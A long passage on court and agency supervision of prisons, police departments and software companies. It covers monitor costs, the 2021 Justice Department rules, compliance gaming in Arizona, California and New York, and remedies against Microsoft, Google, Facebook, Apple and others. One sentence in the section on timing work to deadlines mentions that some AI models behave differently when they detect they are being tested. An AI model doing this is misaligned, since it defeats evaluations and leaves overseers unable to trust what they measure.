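An order's end date can also reflect a change in the law more than conditions in the prison. Seven of the 12 orders ended in 1996 or later, after Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act. In a 2006 study of jail and prison orders, Margo Schlanger found that court supervision continued at a similar level through the 1980s, when many lawyers believed it had faded away, and until the Act reduced the number of both existing and new orders. New crowding suits had peaked in 1980, but old orders lasted so long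 that the total could stay high with few new ones.

School orders last even longer. Of the 480 districts under an order in 1991, 266 had not been released by 2010. Because most large desegregation plans dated from the 1960s and 1970s, many of those districts had spent more than 30 years under court order. Some cases stayed open partly through neglect, as in Plaquemines Parish, so a count of open cases doesn't show how many judges are still actively supervising.

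Recent police decrees have typically included a suggested five-year target for compliance. The Justice Department admitted in 2021 that this target "has often come and gone without formal assessment". East Haven met it, but Los Angeles, New Orleans and Oakland all took more than twice as long. Four departments are too few for a reliable average, but in both the case histories and the statistics, supervision usually lasts much longer than the people who negotiate it expect.

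### What supervision costs

Critics often fail to separate the cost of monitoring a decree from the cost of complying with it. Baltimore's police decree limits the monitoring team to $1.475 million a year, in a city that spends more than $500 million a year on its police. Complying usually costs far more than monitoring. Boylan and Mocan's estimates imply that a statewide prison order raised spending by about $175 million a year in an average state, in 2007 dollars.

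If a state was saving money by leaving sick prisoners untreated, some of the second cost is what it must spend to obey the law, not waste. The monitor's fee is small by comparison, but it creates the conflict of interest that critics in Oakland pointed out.

### The Justice Department's 2021 rules

In September 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland approved 19 changes to how the Justice Department uses monitors in cases against state and local governments. Several deal with that conflict of interest. Each new decree should set an annual limit on the monitor's fees, which the judge can adjust as the city makes progress. The department's lawyers should also consider flat fees instead of hourly billing, and encourage monitors to work at reduced rates or for free. A lead monitor should hold only one such job at a time, partly to answer the complaint that monitoring had become a "cottage industry".

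Other changes deal with delay. Monitors should serve fixed terms of two or three years, and the judge asks the parties and the public about a monitor's performance and costs before deciding whether to renew the term. Within five years, the court should hold a hearing at which the city can present its progress and ask to end all or part of the decree. If work remains, the hearing should produce a plan and timetable for finishing it. The rules also encourage the parties to close individual sections of the decree early and hand monitoring over to the city in stages.

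The Justice Department noted that most judges who receive one of these cases have never handled one before, and proposed a training programme and regular meetings among the judges. It also promised standard assessment tools, because departments had complained that different monitors judged them by different criteria.

These rules are a sensible but modest response to the record. The five-year hearing is a deadline for review, and a city that has not complied stays under the decree. The fee cap limits what a monitor earns in a year, but the monitor can still recommend another year. The rules also applied only to future federal decrees, so they did not cover New Orleans, which had signed its decree in 2012, or Oakland, where private plaintiffs had brought the case.

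The rules have had little chance to work since. Louisville and Minneapolis negotiated decrees while the rules were in force, but the federal government abandoned both before a judge approved them. The Justice Department's website now labels the announcement, *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review*, as archived content that may be outdated. That label doesn't repeal the rules, but they govern how the federal government writes new decrees, and since 2025 it has mostly been trying to end existing ones.

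## Compliance records and audits as evidence of gaming

Judges rely largely on compliance scores when deciding whether to end a decree, and the supervised organisation usually supplies the underlying records. Its managers therefore have a reason to raise the score without improving the conduct it measures. Compliance gaming involves knowingly adopting or keeping a way of counting, recording or scheduling that makes the conduct look better than it is.

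An honest failure can look like gaming. Arizona's prisons once reported that emergency medical equipment was available when inspectors found it missing, and the court's monitors suspected false records. But staff had been careless, sealing emergency bags without checking what was in them.

A defendant may also do everything a decree requires and still leave the plaintiffs dissatisfied. In *Balla v. Idaho*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes a prison that met the medical standards both sides had agreed on and twice earned full accreditation from a national body. Prisoners still said their care was inadequate. After a two-week trial in 2020 on whether the care was unconstitutional, the court ruled for the state.

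Known cases can't show how common gaming is, because undetected gaming leaves no record. The examples below came to light because prisoners had persistent lawyers, an employee spoke out or a camera was running. Some of the people who exposed them also had something to gain, since plaintiffs' lawyers wanted stronger orders and monitors earn fees while supervision lasts.

### Campbell's law and symbolic compliance

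In 1976, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave the usual explanation for gaming. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. One of his examples was police who recorded crimes as less serious offenses when politicians demanded a lower crime rate. A corrupted number misleads the judge, but distorting the activity itself can be worse because it changes how staff treat a patient or a suspect.

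The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how symbolic compliance can develop even when managers are sincere. In her account, set out most fully in *Working Law* (2016), civil rights laws are often vague about what an employer must do, so employers create visible structures, such as written policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. Only some of these change how people behave, but managers, and eventually judges, come to treat their existence as evidence that the employer obeys the law.

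### Changing what a measure counts

The fullest record of gaming comes from Arizona, where prisoners sued over health care in 2012 in *Parsons v. Ryan*, later renamed *Jensen v. Thornell*. Under a settlement that a judge approved in 2015, state employees scored 103 health care measures every month at each of ten prison complexes. The passing mark was 75% in the first year, 80% in the second and 85% after that. The state could stop reporting on any measure it kept above the mark. A private company, Corizon, provided the care.

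In *Jensen v. Pratt* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona recounted how prison officials had altered the scoring of their compliance. One measure had six requirements, and in 2016 officials decided to give partial credit when staff met only some of them. At least a dozen other measures counted time from when a prisoner put a request form in a box. Officials removed the boxes and told prisoners to come to the clinic instead, which left no reliable starting time and inflated the scores. The change wasn't obviously a trick, since a walk-in clinic might have suited patients well, but officials made it without asking the court. In 2018 Judge David Duncan ordered them to put the boxes back.

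The settlement also required that certain patients be "seen" by mental health staff, but did not specify for how long. Marc Stern, a prison doctor whom the court appointed to examine the monitoring, found that visits of two, three and five minutes counted as compliance. Stern (2019) recommended changing or dropping several measures that officials had reported accurately but that were poor tests of care. The settlement's drafters were partly to blame for the short visits, because the state could fairly say it had done what it agreed to.

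That defence ended in 2020, when Judge Roslyn Silver, who had taken over the case from Duncan, ordered a clinician to review each short visit and decide whether it had been meaningful. Officials gave the job to compliance staff who had no mental health training and had not read the patients' records. They later told Silver that a professional review "could not be done". Three prisoners killed themselves in early 2021 after very short visits, and a review found that one of those deaths was possibly avoidable.

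State lawyers also wanted to combine all the measures into one average, which ranged from 78% to 94% during 2020. High scores for keeping legible records could then have offset failures to act on a hospital's instructions when a patient returned to prison. At the Eyman complex, the state reached 85% on the hospital measure in only 14 of the 64 months to April 2021. Eyman's score rose from 15% to 100% and then fell to 11% within eight months of 2017, which casts doubt on whether the state measured care consistently.

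California prisoners had been suing over mental health care since 1990, in *Coleman*. In 2018 Michael Golding, the prison system's chief psychiatrist, wrote a 161-page report accusing officials of misleading the court about how promptly psychiatrists saw patients. Officials reported that nearly everyone was seen on time, but Golding put the true figure at under half. LAist reported that one cause was the practice of restarting a patient's waiting time after a transfer to another prison. If a patient who had to see a psychiatrist within 30 days was transferred after 25 days and again 20 days later, he would have waited 45 days without any record of a late appointment.

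The department's spokeswoman said in KQED's *California Prisons Chief Psychiatrist Says Hidden Data Exposes 'Broken System of Care'* that it "strongly disagrees". The court asked Charles Stevens, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Stevens confirmed many of the allegations but concluded that officials had not deliberately misled the court. Judge Kimberly Mueller then heard witnesses herself and found that officials had deliberately misled the court, according to *Federal court finds California prison officials intentionally presented misleading data on inmate* by RBGG, the prisoners' law firm. Both inquiries found that the figures were inflated, but they disagreed about intent. A court that requires proof of intent before correcting a measure may therefore leave it uncorrected for a long time.

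The inflated figures nearly had a lasting effect on care. The judge recalled at a hearing in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California that the state had asked to employ far fewer psychiatrists, and that the prisoners' lawyers were about to accept when Golding came forward.

### Keeping failures off the record

In 2013 a federal judge ruled that New York police were stopping and searching people unconstitutionally, and appointed a monitor. A police spokesperson told the Amsterdam News (2026) that reported stops fell from over 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025. Much of that fall is probably real, but the count includes only stops that officers write up. In October 2026 the NYPD Monitor still considered unrecorded stops a persistent and significant problem, although the figures were improving.

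An officer who detains someone on suspicion of a crime must file a report. Officers also label their body-camera videos by type of encounter, from a request for information (Level 1) to a stop (Level 3). If an officer treats a stop as a lower-level encounter and files no report, supervisors have nothing to review. Some officers may misjudge when a conversation becomes a stop, so a missing report can be an honest mistake.

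Supervisors review the reports that officers do file, and in the first half of 2025 they approved 99% of stops, 95% of frisks and 94% of searches. Over the same period, both the NYPD's audit unit and the monitor's team found substantial non-compliance, according to the *Monitor's 2025 End of Year Report* (2026). Their agreement matters because the department's auditors had no financial interest in prolonging the case.

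The department's audits also omitted stops by its citywide Community Response Team, one of several specialised units, from March 2023 to March 2026. By the end of 2025, 83% of stops and 62% of searches by the specialised units were lawful, compared with 94% and 79% for patrol officers, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*. Leaving out a unit that scores badly raises the department's average, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

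Arizona's settlement also required officials to choose cases at random. Silver told them in 2019 that their method for the maximum-security units wasn't random, but they kept using it. The state also counted 178 failures on health care measures between March and December 2020, while the court counted 231. Part of the difference came from scores that officials had already admitted were wrong and had agreed to mark as zero. At Rikers, officials went further and let staff leave violent incidents unreported.

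### Timing the work to the deadline

In 2017 Judge Duncan threatened Arizona with a $1,000 fine for each failure to provide the promised care. That September a clinic coordinator emailed a prison doctor, Jan Watson, and asked her to cancel two requests for an infectious disease specialist. One request was 42 days old, and the coordinator wrote that after 30 days "we get nailed for a thousand bucks a day". Watson was also asked by email to cancel a prisoner's heart referral and resubmit it closer to November, so that it would fit within the 60-day limit. The patients still needed specialists, and canceling the requests only restarted the count of days.

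These emails are a clear example of Campbell's law, since the threat of fines made the scores more important and staff changed patients' care to protect them. Duncan removed one incentive to game the scores. In *Parsons v. Ryan* (2017), he treated the 85% mark as a trigger for penalties and ruled that any fine would cover every violation, not only those beyond the 15% allowance.

In June 2018 the court fined the state $1,445,000 for 1,445 violations. Judge Silver later imposed a second fine of $1.1 million. Neither fine brought the state into compliance, partly because the officials were indemnified and would not pay the fines themselves. The state's contract with Corizon also gave the company little reason to improve. The state could charge Corizon $5,000 for each failed measure, but no more than $90,000 a month, which was less than a quarter of what it paid the company each day.

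An organisation can also prepare for an inspection it knows is coming. Staff at New York's housing authority hid leaks and put up false walls before inspections, and some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Adopting a policy on paper

In 2020 the court told New York's police department to set up an early-warning system that would identify officers who made unlawful stops and correct their behaviour. The department created a committee and set thresholds for reviewing officers. In its *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2025), the NYPD Monitor noted that it had already found the system ineffective at changing officers' conduct. An auditor who checked only whether the committee existed would have recorded a success. There is similar doubt about outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme.

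The Arizona settlement had this weakness throughout. It barred the court from ordering the state to hire a specific number or type of staff, although understaffing was the main cause of the poor care. After the settlement collapsed and the case went to trial, Silver found that its measures had covered too little and that officials had exploited the gaps (*Jensen v. Shinn*, 2022).

In April 2023 she replaced the settlement with an injunction that both sides had helped write. It required the state to check its own compliance every month, but almost a year later officials still had no working method for assessing about 130 provisions. By late 2024 they said they were "closing in on 100%". The monitors read the patients' files and put compliance with one requirement, comprehensive mental health evaluations, "closer to 0%". Staff were doing evaluations, but the monitors did not consider them comprehensive.

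### Delay

When a judge counts a plan as progress, delay helps a defendant much as a higher compliance score would. In Arizona, Duncan granted 60 more days in November 2016 so that officials could see whether their latest efforts were working. Silver gave the state a "final" attempt in February 2020, then cancelled the settlement 17 months later. In 2024 she put off contempt proceedings again because the state had agreed to test a new staffing plan at two prison units. According to *Jensen v. Thornell* (2026), the test ran for eight days at one of them.

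The state had some real difficulties because the legislature controlled the budget, and officials said extra money for salaries could not arrive before July 2025. They also pointed to additional staff and successful treatment programmes for hepatitis C and opioid addiction. But they had agreed to the injunction without telling Silver that they might be unable to pay for it, and they seldom penalised their contractor for leaving posts empty.

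According to the ACLU's *Jensen v. Thornell*, Silver decided in February 2026 to put a receiver in charge of prison health care and appointed one in July. The receiver was due to take over on 19 October, but three days earlier an appeals court blocked the transfer while the state appeals. The receiver can continue planning. *Appeals court blocks start of takeover of healthcare operations in Arizona prisons* by the Associated Press (2026) reports that the court thought a takeover could do the state irreparable harm if the state wins, and thought the case raises questions about a federal judge's power over state prisons. For the prisoners, the appeal has the same effect as the earlier delays, although an appeal on those grounds is not gaming.

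### The disputed bill in Maricopa County

A defendant can also gain by exaggerating the cost of a decree. Latino drivers and passengers sued the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2007, and in 2013 Judge Murray Snow ruled that deputies had racially profiled them. He appointed a monitor and later held two successive sheriffs in contempt. By 2025 the county had approved $353 million in spending related to the case, according to ProPublica, and local politicians were citing the cost as a reason to end it.

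Snow ordered a review of the $226 million that the sheriff's office said it had spent on compliance. The Budget Analyst Team (2025), which the monitor had hired, examined records from February 2014 to September 2024. About $163 million of the spending, or 72%, was not directly related to the court's orders, as Axios reported in *Audit* (2025). The remaining $63 million comes to roughly $6 million a year.

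The review did not examine the monitor's own fees or the county's legal costs, so the true total is higher than $63 million. Its analysts also worked for a monitor whose job was at stake in the argument over costs. The misattribution may have been loose bookkeeping, since Snow responded by asking experts to recommend accounting rules for the office to follow. The campaign continued after the finding. In December 2025 the county asked Snow to close the case, Phoenix New Times reported.

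### What exposed the gaming

The most reliable method was to compare the defendant's figures with an independent record of the same events. Body-camera video, for example, can show stops that officers never reported. New York's monitor drew a fixed number of videos from each category, including those that officers had labelled as lower-level encounters or had not labelled. This guarantees enough videos of each kind, but the monitor must weight the results before using them to describe the whole department.

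Raw footage also allows checks that nobody planned when the court wrote its orders. Voigt and Camp (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used language-processing software to study how officers ask people for permission to search them. Officers often used vague phrases such as "can I check", which may leave a person unsure that refusing is an option. A form with a box marked "consent given" would not have recorded the officers' wording.

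In Arizona, the monitors read medical records, interviewed staff and patients, and visited prisons. They found that only 3% of referrals to outside specialists happened on time. The monitors also made mistakes, reporting a backlog of 123,403 medical appointments when the correct figure was 61,479. They corrected the error after the state objected, which is a good reason to let defendants see and challenge a monitor's data.

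Visits revealed that emergency equipment was missing. Unannounced visits should make inspections harder to stage, but this is common sense rather than evidence, since none of these cases included a comparison with announced visits.

Employees revealed what the audits had missed. Watson produced the emails about cancelled referrals. A counsellor, Angela Fischer, testified that colleagues were checking boxes instead of providing care. In California, the chief psychiatrist exposed figures that had gone to the court and its special master. Such witnesses take risks. After Cecelia Edwards, a Corizon administrator, raised concerns and agreed to testify, she learned that the company was investigating her. The California prisoners' lawyers proposed making officials certify the data they gave the court, which would at least make a named person answerable for the numbers. In *Coleman v. Schwarzenegger*,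 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California told both sides to discuss the proposal.

Deaths and other outcomes are harder to disguise than late appointments, but they are imprecise measures of care. Arizona had eight prison suicides in the year to mid-2021, a rate of nearly 24 per 100,000 prisoners, compared with a rate of 16 in state prisons nationally between 2001 and 2016. Each death changed Arizona's rate by about three per 100,000. Someone also has to decide whether better care would have prevented a death, and the monitors found that Arizona's own reviews missed critically important errors.

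Detecting the gaming did not always improve the conduct. Arizona has paid more than $4 million for the health care monitors' work under the 2023 injunction, and Silver still found the care unconstitutional in 2026. New York is a more hopeful sign, because officers' recording of stops has improved while the monitor has been checking it against video.

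## Court and agency orders against software companies

Courts and regulators have also supervised a few software companies, and their orders are the closest precedents for supervising how a company designs an AI system. The evidence in these cases is mostly source code, product settings and internal memos. Most of the orders came from antitrust suits or from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

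### Microsoft's undocumented protocols

In 1998 the federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems, held through Windows. The courts found that it had obstructed Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java, which might have become rival platforms for running other software. One judge ordered the company split in two, but an appeals court reversed the order. Microsoft then settled with the federal government and some of the states. In November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the consent decree and imposed a similar judgment for the states that had not settled. She likened designing the remedy to "trying to shoe a galloping horse". The decree was to last five years, half the usual term, because she feared that ten years would turn it into regulation.

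The Microsoft decree created a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft and the government each chose one, and those two chose the third. The committee could read the Windows source code, interview employees, demand documents and investigate complaints from other companies (Page and Childers 2007, *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*). Microsoft gave it office space and paid its expenses. The committee reported to the government every six months but couldn't punish Microsoft. Government lawyers couldn't use its findings directly in court, but they could use them to guide their own search for evidence.

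Most of the decree banned particular business tactics. The trouble came from a requirement that Microsoft license its communications protocols, the rules for messages between office computers and the central servers that store files and check passwords. The licenses were meant to let rivals write server software that worked with Windows computers as smoothly as Microsoft's own did. No court had found that Microsoft misused the protocols, but Kollar-Kotelly wanted the decree to stay relevant as more computing moved onto networks.

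Ten technical writers produced more than 5,000 pages of documentation by August 2002. A year later only four companies had taken licences. The government's lawyers concentrated at first on the price and terms of the licence, and almost two years passed before anyone tested the documents properly. In 2004 the committee began measuring them against a 40-page standard. It also hired engineers to test the documentation by writing small programs with it. When an engineer got stuck, the committee filed a report, and Microsoft had 7, 17 or 32 days to respond, depending on how serious the problem was. By February 2006 the committee had filed over 1,000 reports and Microsoft had resolved 300.

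Microsoft had also started building a tool, code-named Troika, to check the documents automatically against real network traffic, but later admitted to Judge Kollar-Kotelly that it had badly underestimated the work. In May 2006 Robert Muglia, a senior vice-president, decided that fixing problems one at a time had failed and proposed rewriting much of the documentation. The government valued him so highly that it persuaded the judge to amend the judgment so that it named him and kept him on the project.

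Much of the difficulty came from inside Microsoft. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had never systematically documented the technology and that engineers who understood it had left. The committee had to reverse-engineer parts of Windows and sometimes wrote the documentation itself. Its staff grew to 40 by 2006, while Microsoft's team grew from 10 people to 800 by late 2008. That effort can't be attributed to the American decree alone, because European regulators were demanding similar documents and fined Microsoft €280.5 million in 2006 for inadequate ones.

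The delays prolonged the decree. In 2006 Kollar-Kotelly extended the protocol requirement by two years, to November 2009. In 2008 she extended most of the states' other provisions to the same date because the documentation was so late. The government then asked for another 18 months. It expected "thousands of technical documentation issues" to remain even after the documents were substantially complete, according to a filing quoted in techpartner.news' *US DOJ extends cut off date for Microsoft oversight*. The decree ended on 12 May 2011, after eight and a half years.

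### Whether the Microsoft decree worked

Page and Childers judged the protocol programme a failure. By June 2007, 29 of the thousands of companies that wrote server software had taken licences that normally carried a royalty. These licensees had released 14 products, none of which looked like a potential rival to Windows. Microsoft had temporarily waived its fees, offered 500 hours of free technical help and opened a testing laboratory, which one company used. Most developers apparently didn't need the protocols, because they could connect to Windows in other ways. Page and Childers concluded that the court had ordered a complex engineering project without showing that anyone wanted the result, and that it was poorly equipped to supervise the project.

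They also question how the committee measured progress. The number of problems it found depended partly on how many engineers searched for them, and Microsoft said it knew of no licensee that had been unable to use a protocol because of these problems. This is the reverse of compliance gaming. The overseers set a demanding measure and Microsoft spent heavily to meet it, but the measure had little to do with whether Windows faced more competition.

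Other assessments are more favourable. The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credited the case with opening the market to fair competition. Web services and smartphones were competing with Windows by then, but it is hard to tell how much the decree contributed. Arnao and colleagues call the committee indispensable because it turned vague requirements into deadlines and tests. It also examined new products before their release, building tools to check Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 for compliance. But their account relies heavily on an article co-written by Ron Schnell, who ran the committee from 2005 to 2011, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Making Big Tech Antitrust Remedies Stick Beyond the Courtroom*.

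The two assessments are compatible because the committee was good at finding out whether Microsoft had done what the decree required, but it couldn't make a poorly chosen requirement useful. The legal scholar Harry First draws a related lesson in *Antitrust remedies and the Big Tech platform cases*, advising government lawyers to lay the groundwork for the remedy they want during the main trial instead of waiting for a separate hearing.

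### Google search and its chatbots

The Microsoft committee became the model for a larger one in the Google search case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements beside search results, through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and declined to ban payments for default placement. Instead, Google must give qualified competitors some of its data about web pages and users' searches, and supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own. The final judgment of December 2025 runs for six years. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that most of it was due to take effect after 180 days, but that the technical committee could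 start at once.

Chatbots became serious rivals to search engines between Mehta's ruling on liability and his decision on remedies. Google argued that they lay outside the markets the trial had covered. Mehta included them in his remedies order because people use them to look things up, and he didn't want Google to carry its dominance from search into AI. For example, Google may not require phone makers to install its chatbot, Gemini, as a condition of getting its app store.

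Even defining an AI product was difficult. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the government's proposed definition covered anything that used generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google's might have covered little beyond Gemini and Google Assistant. Judge Mehta's definition covers products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. It should cover future products as well as Gemini, though Google could dispute whether answering questions is a "principal" function of a new one. The judgment regulates how Google distributes its chatbots but sets no rules for how it trains them or how safe their answers must be.

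The committee has five members, whose expertise must include software, AI and behavioural science. The federal government, one group of states and Google choose one member each, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. Members may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, and may not do so for a year after leaving. Google pays for the committee, which can inspect the company's source code and algorithms and must initially report to the government every three months. Members may not speak publicly about their work, and their reports are confidential, whereas police monitors usually publish theirs. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and users' data, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from checking the committee's work.

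Google can go to Mehta to challenge any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. He wrote that he was "wary of being called in as a referee" and said he was sceptical of both sides' promise to bring him only the most important disputes. The judgment also has terms to discourage some forms of delay. Competitors can receive search results for five years from the date they sign a licence. Google wanted every licence to end with the judgment, which would have rewarded it for drawing out negotiations.

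European experience gives some reason for that caution. After an EU decision about Android phones, Google had to offer users a choice of search engine. It auctioned the places on the choice screen, which favoured search engines that made the most money from each user, and replaced the auction two years later. Arnao and colleagues present this as formal compliance that defeated the purpose of the order. Some of them work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which would gain from a strict remedy against Google, but regulators did press Google to change the design.

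Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole case, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, while the government and the states challenge the remedies, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. Google did not try to stop the preparatory work, so the committee could be set up during the appeal. In August 2026 outside groups filed briefs. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) argues that Google is now using payments for default placement to dominate AI as it dominated search. If that is right, Mehta's remedies still allow Google to cause the harm he correctly identified as a danger.

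### Facebook and the assessors it paid

When the FTC accuses a company of deceiving consumers, the company usually signs a settlement order that lasts 20 years. No judge supervises the order, as one would a court's decree. If the company breaks it, the government has to go to court for a penalty.

Facebook agreed to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after the agency accused it of publishing information that it had told users they could keep private. The order took effect in 2012 and required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its assessments.

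Facebook's design undermined its promises to users. A user could limit posts to friends, but an app that a friend installed could still collect the user's information, and the setting to prevent this was on a different page. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million users through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded, in its assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017, that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

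PwC could reach that conclusion without falsifying anything, because in this kind of assessment management describes the controls it has adopted and the assessor checks whether the company operates them. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that such reports fall well short of audits because they rely on the company's own assertions. A company can pass even if none of its controls covers what a friend's app can collect. This resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman described in employers. Facebook also passed PwC's first assessment, in 2013, although The New York Times reported that PwC had found limited evidence that Facebook checked how device makers used the data it shared with them.

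In July 2019 the FTC, voting three to two, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating the 2012 order. It was by far the largest penalty the agency had obtained for a privacy violation, and equal to about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The government alleged that Facebook had kept giving some developers data about users' friends for years after saying it would stop, and had targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people supplied for security. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

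According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), the new order requires a privacy committee of independent directors, which the FTC's majority intended as a check on Mark Zuckerberg's power to make privacy decisions alone. Zuckerberg must also personally certify compliance, and the outside assessor must gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers say. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Facebook still pays for the assessments, and the earlier ones had all been favourable, so this finding suggests that the stricter rules for assessors helped, though it doesn't show that users' data is safer.

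### Deleting a trained model

A fine lets a company keep whatever it built from the data in question, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models along with their training data. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a review of nearly 100 past remedies, recommends requiring companies to delete unlawfully collected data or give up the benefits they gained from it.

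The best-known early example is the FTC's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software that it sold to businesses, misled many users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and kept photos after people closed their accounts. In 2021 the company agreed to delete the photos of users who had left, the facial data it had taken without consent, and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' images or facial data.

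The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The errors were more likely in areas where most residents were black or Asian. A 2024 order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to assess the risks to customers before using other automated systems that identify people by their bodies, and to test those systems' accuracy every year. These continuing duties resemble a structural remedy more than deletion does, but Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so there was little time to see whether the duties worked.

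Deletion suits a court with little technical knowledge, because the judge doesn't have to decide how a better model should work. It also needs little supervision once the company has complied. But compliance is hard to verify, because a company can easily copy a model and an inspector can't prove that no copy remains. A company could also train a second model on the first one's answers, and lawyers could argue over whether the order covers the second. Deletion may also come too late to punish the company. Everalbum's successor said it had released a new facial recognition model, built without Ever users' data, months before the FTC acted.

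Deleting a model is also a crude remedy. Everalbum could replace its model at a modest cost, but a large language model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the disputed data may be a tiny fraction of its training data. A judge would have to choose between destroying a product that millions of people use and letting the company keep most of what it gained. Researchers are developing methods to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, but a court would need experts to assess whether they had worked.

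### Apple's 27% commission

In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on most of an antitrust suit brought by Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*. Apple took up to 30% of payments inside iPhone apps, and she found that it broke California law by banning developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. Her injunction, which fit in one paragraph and needed no monitor, ordered Apple to let apps include buttons and links to outside payment pages.

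When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase, a developer would save 30 cents in commission but typically spend at least that much on payment processing. Apple also restricted the placement and appearance of links and showed a full-screen warning to users who tapped them. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

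Apple could defend each choice separately. The injunction hadn't mentioned a commission, and warnings about unfamiliar websites can protect people. Epic asked the judge to hold Apple in contempt, and she ordered Apple to hand over internal records of how it made these decisions. They showed that Apple had compared ways of complying and predicted their effect on its income. One senior executive, Phil Schiller, had argued against the commission, but Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with the finance team. Employees writing the warning had discussed how to make it sound scary. Apple had told the court that an outside study justified the commission, but the records showed that it had decided to charge one before it had the study.

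In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt. She wrote that a finance executive had lied under oath, and she asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. She also barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases made through links and from controlling how the links looked. That December an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a ban on all commission went too far.

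Gonzalez Rogers didn't need to read any code, because the central question was why Apple had chosen the design, and judges have long experience of inferring motives from documents. The method relied on Epic, a rich opponent with a strong interest in pursuing the case, and it still took 15 months from Apple's new rules to the contempt ruling. It also relied on Apple's employees having written down what they were thinking. Executives who have read the ruling may be more careful, and lawyers can try to keep more discussions confidential by taking part in them.

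### Software compared with a jail

Once a software company decides to comply with an order, it can usually do it much faster than a jail can. The New York City jails have to change how thousands of guards behave on every shift. Apple rewrote its American app store rules within days of the contempt ruling, and developers soon began adding links. Companies like Apple and Google also have less excuse to cite the cost of compliance than a sheriff who depends on a legislature for money.

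Software is also easier to test. An inspector can run the same version repeatedly under controlled conditions, but nobody can rerun a fight in a cell block to see whether a guard would have acted differently. The Microsoft committee could try to build a working program from the documentation, which gave it better evidence than any company report. Developers usually keep earlier versions of their code and a record of who changed it, so a later inspector can often reconstruct what happened.

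A software company can reverse a change as quickly as it made it. It can also show different versions of a product to different users, so an inspector who tests one account may never see the version that harms people. Products also change faster than courts work. The Microsoft committee was still improving documentation for older versions of Windows when it had to start examining Windows 7. By contrast, a supervised jail usually stays in the same building, with many of the same problems, for decades.

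The people affected by a software company's violation are also less likely to notice it. Prisoners know when a guard has hit them, and their complaints started many of the older cases, but a Facebook user had no way to see that a friend's quiz had collected her data. Companies hurt by an antitrust violation are better placed to complain, which may be one reason Epic exposed Apple's evasion in 15 months while Facebook kept passing its assessments for years.

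Overseers' technical skill was most useful when the order gave them something definite to test. Engineers could tell whether a Microsoft document was accurate, although accurate documents did little for competition. PwC checked whether Facebook operated its privacy controls, but users needed to know whether outsiders were getting their data. Neither Facebook order set a numerical limit on how often that could happen. After Facebook was renamed Meta, it accepted numerical targets in a case about housing advertisements.

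## The court-supervised algorithm for Meta's housing advertisements

From June 2022 to 27 June 2026, a federal court had authority over part of the software that decides which Facebook users see housing advertisements. The settlement in *United States v. Meta Platforms* required that software to meet numerical targets, and is the fullest test so far of a court overseeing a machine-learning system.

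### How an advertisement misses part of its audience

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in advertisements. The case began in 2019, when the federal housing department charged Facebook with violating the act. Facebook settled with civil rights groups that year and limited how housing advertisers could choose their audiences. According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department said the settlement did not address the machine-learning algorithms that deliver advertisements.

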